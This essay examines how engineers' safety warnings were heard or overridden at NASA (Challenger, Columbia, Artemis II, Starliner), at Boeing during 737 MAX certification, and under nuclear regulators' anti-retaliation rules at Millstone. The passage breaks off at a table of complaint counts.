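Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. At ignition, pressure inside the booster bent the joint and widened the gap between the segments, so the rings had to spring into place within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F (38°C), lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C), and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F (10°C).

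They ran the test because of a flight that January, the coldest launch up to then, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters afterwards and found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints. Hot gas had got past the primary ring, a leak engineers call blow-by. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that this inspection drove him to oppose the Challenger launch.

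The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces much of what the engineers wrote and said. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a joint failure could cost lives. Lund set up a task force, but other departments were slow to help it. Robert Ebeling, another manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues on the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

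### The teleconference

Ebeling called a meeting on the afternoon of 27 January, after hearing the forecast. He also phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald asked for a presentation from the engineers and insisted that they, not the programme managers, should make the decision.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised its concerns with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and chose not to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme.

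The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold rings would seal more slowly. NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October. Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. The forecast for launch time was 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C).

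Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its answer.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule. He later said he may have used words like these but doubted that they went out over the telephone link.

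Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers and stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but he did not persuade them either. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the backup ring would hold if the primary did not.

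When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Managers took the silence for agreement, as Morrison and Milliken's work would predict. Boisjoly was listening, but he had already said all he could, and he believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. Hardy and Marshall's director, William Lucas, later testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how many Thiokol engineers were against it.

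In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch below the temperature for which the motor was qualified. He also cited ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and told him about the ships but not about the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the O-ring concern.

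### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, as AI developers would have to show that training a model was safe under the safety cases that some people propose. According to Boisjoly's testimony, a colleague remarked the night before the Challenger launch that the engineers instead had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund gave a similar account when the commission asked why he had changed his mind. He said he had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to Marshall, and did not realize until days later that he had been asked to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

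Kilminster and his colleagues had told NASA that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data meant waiting for warmer weather if Thiokol had to show that the rings would seal, but launching if it had to show that they would fail. The engineers could not have proved that the rings would fail even with much better evidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that only one of the joints had failed, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

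### The flights left off the charts

Thiokol's engineers drew up 13 charts in a few hours. Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, criticises the charts for giving temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Because both flights had blow-by, an engineer could say that it had happened on the coldest motor and on the hottest.

Listing every flight with O-ring damage would not have helped much either. The seven such flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious relationship between temperature and damage. The relationship appears only when the flights without damage are included, as they were in the Rogers Commission's analysis after the accident.

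| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300, because only 35 of the 10,626 possible sets of four flights contain only damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, since nobody had proposed the test in advance and one of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea. Even so, launching at a temperature more than 20 degrees below that of any earlier flight was clearly a gamble.

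Tufte believes that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a proper chart. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, which Boisjoly co-wrote, replies that the engineers did not have the temperatures to plot. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the data they needed, but nobody had routinely collected launch temperatures, and someone would have had to calculate how cold the O-rings themselves were. On the coldest flight, the air had warmed to about 66°F while the rings were still at 53°F. The engineers also worried more about a ring failing to seal than about erosion, in which gas eats into a ring that has sealed. Blow-by (gas leaking past a ring) at 75°F therefore added to their concern, although NASA used it against them.

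This reply clears the engineers of incompetence but doesn't strengthen the case they made that night. They also had contrary evidence from four ground tests at 47 to 50°F, in which the rings had held. Neither NASA nor Thiokol compiled the temperatures in the year after the cold flight. A better chart might have persuaded Hardy, who had asked for evidence, but it would not have proved that the joint would fail.

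### Normalisation of deviance

The commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of Challenger, according to NASA's *Power to Explore*, an official history of the Marshall center. The commission concluded that Marshall's managers had kept a known hazard from their superiors, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Many readers took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with the same impression, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) calls a calculation amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it so much that intentional wrongdoing or harm results.

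The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which people gradually come to see something they once considered a fault as normal. A driver whose brakes squeal might at first plan to see a mechanic, but after a month without an accident decide that the car just sounds like that.

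The designers of the shuttle's booster joints expected no erosion of the O-rings. In 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. Engineers later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and found in a test that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, so they called the erosion acceptable. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then imposed a launch constraint, which meant that nobody should fly until engineers had fixed the problem or explained why it was safe to continue. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Richard Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe landing made the next risk look smaller.

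The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had also gone along with flying despite the O-ring problem. Boisjoly testified that tests had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions. In December 1985 McDonald asked Marshall to mark the problem as closed in its tracking system, although Thiokol had not solved it. When McDonald's colleague Brian Russell was asked why he had drafted the request, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

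In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Robert Allinson objects that she turns the launch into a routine event for which nobody is to blame. According to Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), McDonald's memoir gives a somewhat different understanding of the decision than Vaughan's book does. Normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with a bad joint in January 1986, but it is a weaker explanation of the managers' decision the night before the launch, when they had a specific warning about conditions outside all their experience. One commissioner told Mulloy that if he himself had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

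Thiokol's managers knowingly overrode their engineers, but nothing in the testimony indicates that they expected the joint to fail. Hardy refused to launch over Thiokol's objection, which suggests there were risks he would not take to keep to a schedule. The managers can still be blamed for demanding proof of danger and for telling their superiors so little.

### What became of Boisjoly and McDonald

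McDonald told the commission about the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Four of the engineers testified publicly on 25 February. NASA officials replied that the data "didn't hold together", as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported.

Thiokol then took away much of the two men's responsibility. Edward Markey, a member of the House of Representatives, introduced a resolution threatening to bar the company from future NASA contracts because of how it had treated its witnesses. Thiokol relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Markey's threat worked because the company depended on NASA, which had also helped to bring about its reversal on the night of the launch.

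Boisjoly never returned to his career at Thiokol. Markey's resolution could pressure the company to restore his job, but it could not stop some colleagues from shunning him. He went on medical leave later in 1986 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) calls these strikes a second case of normalised deviance, citing the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003. Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of that report, so the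 board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

The day after Columbia's launch, NASA staff and contractors saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle's wing, but they could not tell how much damage it had done. The accident investigation board counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. One came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer at the Johnson Space Center and co-chair of the team assessing the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures. The managers she consulted named nobody, and she did not ask Rocha's team. On 22 January NASA withdrew the request it had begun to make to the Defense Department.

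That day Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing its seven astronauts. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

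According to the board, managers wanted the engineers to show that the damage was dangerous before asking for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to show this. As before the Challenger accident, those who feared a disaster had to prove the danger. Some engineers said they had not pressed harder because they expected colleagues and managers to ridicule them. The Thiokol engineers had made their case to people who could stop a launch, but Rocha's team sent its request through the engineering department instead of the managers running the mission, so Ham treated it as a question about procedure.

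### The reforms

The board recommended that NASA give responsibility for technical standards, and for all exceptions to them, to engineers who did not report to the managers of a programme's budget and schedule. NASA calls this *independent technical authority*. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. In 2003 the agency also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses with headquarters funding. An engineer in Boisjoly's position could ask the center for the data that his own managers had been slow to provide.

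NASA also wrote a procedure for *dissenting opinions*. An employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, and a higher manager decides. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. When Reinartz asked his question on the telephone, an objector had to interrupt a meeting after a decision. The procedure gives an objector more time and a written record.

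In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them and overruled them. They put their objection on record but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, and both men kept their jobs. But they were senior officials whose job was to judge the risk, so their case is weak evidence that a junior engineer would feel as free to object.

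### Artemis II and Starliner

After retiring from NASA, Charles Camarda objected to the heat shield the agency had decided to use on Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. The shield was made of the same material as the one on the uncrewed Orion capsule, which had lost chunks of charred material on its return from the Moon in 2022. Camarda had been a NASA research scientist for two decades before becoming an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Wise describes him posting his warnings on LinkedIn and X. He told AccuWeather he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen.

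On 8 January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, brought Camarda and another former astronaut together with the engineers who had investigated Orion's heat shield. He also invited two reporters, one of whom described the arrangements in Ars Technica's *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda complains that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision to fly final and that he was not allowed to present his case. According to a more favorable account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns. In both accounts, he backed the decision at the outset. Camarda could question NASA's engineers, which outsiders rarely get to do, but he had little prospect of changing the outcome.

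NASA did have a technical case, based on a more gradual path through the atmosphere. Orion's programme manager said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the heat shield could still lose some material, though less than before. Another critic objected in Scientific American that NASA had not tested the shield again without a crew. He put the chance of failure between one in five and one in 50 but thought the mission would probably succeed. A safe return therefore could not show which side had judged the risk correctly, just as 24 shuttle flights had not shown that the O-rings were safe.

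KEYT reported that, according to NASA officials, mission managers had agreed unanimously to launch Artemis II. Lucas had also heard of a unanimous position on the morning of the Challenger launch. Unanimity among mission managers is more informative when their engineers have had a formal way to object, but it still does not show how many of those engineers had doubts.

The dispute over the Starliner capsule took place inside NASA and Boeing, the contractor that built it. Starliner carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, but several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe for the crew, but NASA managers decided that summer to bring it back empty without waiting for proof that it would fail.

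In February 2026 NASA put the Starliner flight in its most serious class of mishap, the same class as the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). The agency also released a 311-page investigation, which describes communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026). In a letter to staff quoted in Ars Technica's *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*, NASA chief Isaacman wrote that the most troubling failure "is not hardware" but decision-making and leadership. Boeing responded that the report would reinforce its work to improve the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

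By then the reforms had been in place for about two decades and had not prevented a failure of leadership that Isaacman thought could make NASA's culture unfit for human spaceflight. But NASA published this self-criticism after a flight in which nobody died, whereas the Thiokol engineers' warnings became public only after an accident killed seven people.

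## Boeing engineers and the 737 MAX

NASA could overrule Boeing on Starliner because its own managers decided whether the capsule was fit to carry astronauts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner model before US airlines can fly it, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

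In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Some Boeing employees had asked about this danger, or warned of others, before the first crash. Many of their messages appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff judge Boeing harshly, whereas the company and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The investigators picked the emails they quote from an estimated 600,000 pages, so the emails are a poor guide to how Boeing usually treated its engineers' concerns.

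### Employees who approve their employer's designs

Under *delegated certification*, a manufacturer's staff approve designs on the regulator's behalf. At Boeing, authorised representatives do this for the FAA, but Boeing pays and manages them. An engineer deciding for the FAA whether a brake meets the standard might also hear from her manager that the brake is holding up the schedule.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate some of its work, since its staff is limited and the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. It has done so for more than 50 years, as have regulators in other countries, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger death. Under the 2005 version of the programme, the FAA meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the new and safety-critical ones.

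In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version.

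Boeing formally bore the burden of proof, since a manufacturer must show that its design complies with the standards and the FAA must find that it does. But under delegation, Boeing employees did both jobs. The House committee found several cases in which authorised representatives raised a safety concern inside Boeing but did not pass it on to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

An employee who did go to the FAA might not have found it very independent. Its senior managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of FAA staff that a contractor reported in 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

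### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, when certification work on the MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, and more than 520 took part. Of the authorised representatives who answered, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those, or about 31 percent of the representatives who answered, reported it in more than one situation. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of having two roles. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

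The survey measured perceptions, and engineers may differ in whether they feel pressed when a manager asks for the third time when a report will be ready. The figures also don't show how many representatives approved something they thought was wrong. But the FAA was relying on these representatives' independent judgement, and a large minority of them doubted that Boeing always let them exercise it.

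When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, about the 39 percent, he replied that 97 percent of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be right, because employees who know how to report pressure may still believe that doing so is risky or useless. Morrison and Milliken identify these two beliefs as the root of organisational silence. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited its response.

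### Questions about MCAS

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. When the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

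The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for an Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer, who was also an authorised representative, asked colleagues by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The engineer also asked whether the software did any checking. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was undoing his stabiliser adjustments. The same engineer studied the flight data and recommended logging the problem so that Boeing would track it until it was resolved, and one of the test pilots logged it.

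Two days after the flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either flight that crashed. When another engineer asked about the pilot's problem, a colleague replied that it was probably not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The crew of the Indonesian plane, Lion Air flight 610, fought MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

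At a review meeting on 22 June 2016, engineers discussed both problems. They chose an "easy fix", in the words of the minutes, for the problem the test pilot had found. For the other problem, a falsely high sensor reading, they concluded that other systems would react to the failure, that the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison, and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned. They also decided against further flight tests.

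Boeing later told Congress that its experts had expected pilots to cope with repeated activation of MCAS by using well-known procedures. Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds, as FAA guidance on a similar fault allowed. But a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a test and found the result catastrophic, and an international panel of regulators could find no studies to support the guidance. The assumption was not absurd, since the Lion Air crew that flew the same aircraft the day before the crash recovered from the same fault. However, a third pilot in the cockpit had told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

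Managers overruled the Challenger engineers, who had recommended against a launch. The MCAS engineers, by contrast, mostly asked questions, and other engineers gave them confident answers that turned out to be wrong. Someone in that position may stop objecting because the answer seems good enough, even if no manager has threatened them. The MCAS engineers needed someone outside the project to test the answers, and protection from retaliation would have done little for them.

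The FAA could have done that if it had understood the redesign. Boeing says it repeatedly told the agency that MCAS would now operate at low speeds. The regulators' panel found that the company had not updated the certification plans and some other documents to include this change, and that the information the FAA did have was scattered among groups that were not in contact. The panel believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have required an *issue paper*, a document that sets out a certification problem for closer study. The MAX had 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS.

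Early in 2019, between the two crashes, FAA staff drafted a review of how the agency had handled MCAS. They found gaps in what Boeing had told them, but no "noncompliances". A dangerous design can meet the rules and be certified if the rules assume too much about pilots.

### Ewbank and the airspeed backup

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add a feature called synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally measures its airspeed with small tubes on the nose. If they fail, synthetic airspeed gives pilots a substitute, which a computer estimates from other data, including satellite positioning, the last known wind and the angle of attack. Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, it can also expose a faulty sensor like the ones that triggered MCAS.

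The 787 already had the feature. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. Managers twice turned it down because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", according to Ewbank's later complaint, which HeraldNet quotes. When engineers raised it a third time, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, rejected it for the same reasons.

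The training objection came from Boeing's promise to airlines. The company was determined that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator time. In a 2013 email, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would change an emergency checklist that pilots had to memorise, and would probably put that goal at risk. Teal was both responsible for the design and deputy manager of the programme. The proposal never went to a committee of engineers with no stake in the schedule, though such a committee might have made the same choice.

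Ewbank resigned in 2015 after Boeing dismissed his concerns, but returned in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020). He filed an internal ethics complaint only in 2019, after the second crash. Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money* reports that he waited because he feared retaliation. In the complaint, he described "a suppressive cultural attitude towards criticism of corporate policy". Boeing gave the complaint to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019), although the company would not confirm to reporters that the complaint existed.

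Ewbank's main objection was to a decision Boeing was probably entitled to make. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told investigators he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it. He said Boeing sometimes refused changes because of schedule or cost, or because they added a function "that wasn't required". More seriously, Ewbank also alleged that Boeing had hidden data on in-flight safety incidents from European regulators.

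It is uncertain whether the feature would have saved anyone. Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max* notes that Ewbank was not sure it would have at the time of the complaint. By June 2020, when he wrote to a Senate committee, he believed it might have prevented both crashes, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. The House committee thought it could have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian pilots correctly diagnosed the problem without it but still could not save the plane.

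### Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson was concerned about how Boeing built the plane. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, and a retired Navy captain who had commanded a squadron. In June 2018 Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. On 9 June he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to say that employees were exhausted and were bypassing established procedures, deliberately or not. He recommended stopping the production line until they had caught up.

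Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and the schedule second. It took Pierson more than five weeks and another email to get a meeting. By his account, he told Campbell that the military would stop an operation that showed such signs, and Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising the production rate. Pierson retired early that August, mainly because he thought management was not taking the problems seriously. Within weeks the *Seattle Times* reported that the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule.

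After the Lion Air crash he tried again from outside the company. He could not reach the Boeing employee leading the company's part in the accident investigation, so in December he wrote to Muilenburg. A company lawyer called him in January. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of Boeing's board and asked them to share his concerns with the accident investigators and the FAA. None replied, and a second MAX crashed less than three weeks later.

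Pierson and his lawyers then sent three letters to the FAA, three to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and one to the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA interviewed him only after he testified to the House committee in December 2019 and members of both parties pressed the agency's head to act. It also interviewed more than a dozen employees at Renton. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but conceded that it had not changed the production rate.

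The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. Pierson himself was cautious, writing to Boeing's lawyers that mistakes "may have been made" on the Lion Air aircraft. His warning still deserved a proper answer, because a factory can produce defective planes without any of them crashing that year. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, without seriously injuring anyone. Investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective FAA inspections, according to Michigan Public (2025). The accident shows that Pierson's general fear was reasonable, although it happened more than five years after his email and so is not evidence that the planes he saw in 2018 were defective.

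Pierson had more rank than most dissenters and could afford to leave. He wrote to people who could halt production, but everyone he approached before the second crash worked for Boeing or sat on its board. The committee that finally heard him had no stake in aircraft deliveries and had set up its own telephone line for whistleblowers.

### Penalties for pressing a representative

The FAA had known for years that delegation created conflicts of interest. Boeing paid $12 million to resolve a group of enforcement cases in a settlement that took effect in 2016, which also required the two managers in charge of its authorised representatives to stop advocating for the company. The problem continued, and the FAA opened investigations of Boeing's delegation programme in June 2019 and March 2020. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) urged the agency to pursue them vigorously.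 That August, the FAA (2020) proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging that managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on representatives or interfered with their work. Most of the total, $1,066,655, was for structuring the programme improperly.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3,139,319 in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the violations concerned quality at the Renton factory and at a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. But the agency also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The representative had already determined that the plane did not comply with the standards. Boeing, which had 30 days to respond, said it was reviewing the proposal and still working to strengthen its safety culture (Claims Journal, 2025).

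Unlike the MCAS engineers, this representative had reached a clear decision, and the regulator treated the pressure as an offence in its own right. But the proposed fine was small compared with Boeing's profits. In 2018, its best year, Boeing made nearly $20 billion in gross profit, a rate that would cover the fine in less than an hour and a half. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so Congress would have had to raise the limit before the regulator could seek a larger fine.

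## Nuclear engineers and a regulator that polices retaliation

The FAA's 2025 case against Boeing protected an employee who was working on the agency's behalf, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, bars plant owners and their contractors from punishing any employee for raising a safety concern. It can revoke the licence of an owner who does so. The NRC also has a formal procedure for its own staff who think the agency has made a mistake.

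### Retaliation as a breach of the rules

A nuclear worker whose employer retaliates can complain to the Labor Department under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay damages and back wages. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.7, also prohibits such retaliation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NRC may respond with a fine or by suspending or revoking the licence. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) lists reporting possible violations to the agency as an example of what the rule protects.

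The second rule gives the employer a stronger reason to comply, because a nuclear company needs the NRC's permission to run its reactors. OSHA had no such power over ExxonMobil, so the company could keep selling oil while defying the order to reinstate Gulden and Burch.

An employee who has raised a concern can still lose a job for other reasons, so the two sides often argue about the manager's motive. They may also argue about what counts as harm. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, describes a case in which Florida Power & Light and a contractor cancelled a supervisor's planned transfer. The companies said he had suffered no harm because he had lost no working time. The NRC answered that a reasonable person would disagree and that the cancellation might discourage others from speaking up, and it proposed a fine of $232,000.

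### Millstone

These protections did little for employees at Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected to how it handled spent fuel at Unit 1. Spent fuel keeps giving off heat, so operators store it in a pool of water, which is safe only if its cooling system can remove that heat. In the autumn of 1995, NRC investigators identified potential violations in how the company refuelled the unit and ran the pool's cooling system, according to Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*.

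Galatis's employer had known for years that it treated objectors badly. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) summarises the company's own reviews since 1991, which found that managers "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". Over the ten years that NRC staff reviewed, Millstone's employees brought the agency an average of 42 allegations a year. Employees believed that the company did not properly discipline managers who had retaliated.

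The NRC had already cited the company for violations, with little effect. According to the State of Connecticut, a state advisory council held the NRC partly responsible, and its concerns included the failure of both the company and the NRC to respond promptly to employees.

The reactors were shut because of technical problems, not retaliation. Unit 1 closed for planned refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC told the company to report on its corrective actions before restarting it. The company closed the other two units in February and March 1996 after finding that safety equipment did not meet requirements. That June the NRC put all three in its most serious category, so none could restart without a decision by the commissioners. In October it made the treatment of employees a condition of restart.

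The NRC later proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest until then, and the company did not contest it, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. The shutdown probably did more to change the company's behaviour, because Unit 3 was closed for more than two years and sold no electricity in that time.

### Measuring whether people would speak

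Under the order, the company had to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and pay an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to watch it carry out the plan. The overseers could go anywhere on the site and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit the findings first. If an employee would not take a concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.

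Northeast Utilities hired Little Harbor Consultants. The consultants' contract barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended (Travers 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Without this restriction, they might have written favorable reports in the hope of more work. But when the order was about to end, the company asked to keep them on for periodic reviews, and the NRC's staff did not object because they thought the consultants had been suitably critical. A future overseer who knew of this exception might still expect a similar offer.

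The consultants interviewed 239 workers from across the site in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. They asked, among other things, whether workers would raise a concern and whether they trusted the company to deal with it. Using the interviews, case files and their own observations, the consultants graded the plant on 12 attributes of a good safety culture. The grades ran from red through three shades of yellow to green, and the two lowest grades were not good enough for restart.

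The company had meanwhile enlarged the staff of its employee concerns programme from three or four people to about 25 and trained its supervisors in the law. It set up a panel of employees that monitored the programme and had to approve the restart. In the summer of 1997, about nine months after the order, managers punished two contractors who worked on valves and then had to reverse the decision. The company then created a board of managers to review every proposed reprimand, demotion or dismissal for signs of retaliation.

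Callan also counted the complaints, as they stood in April 1998.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
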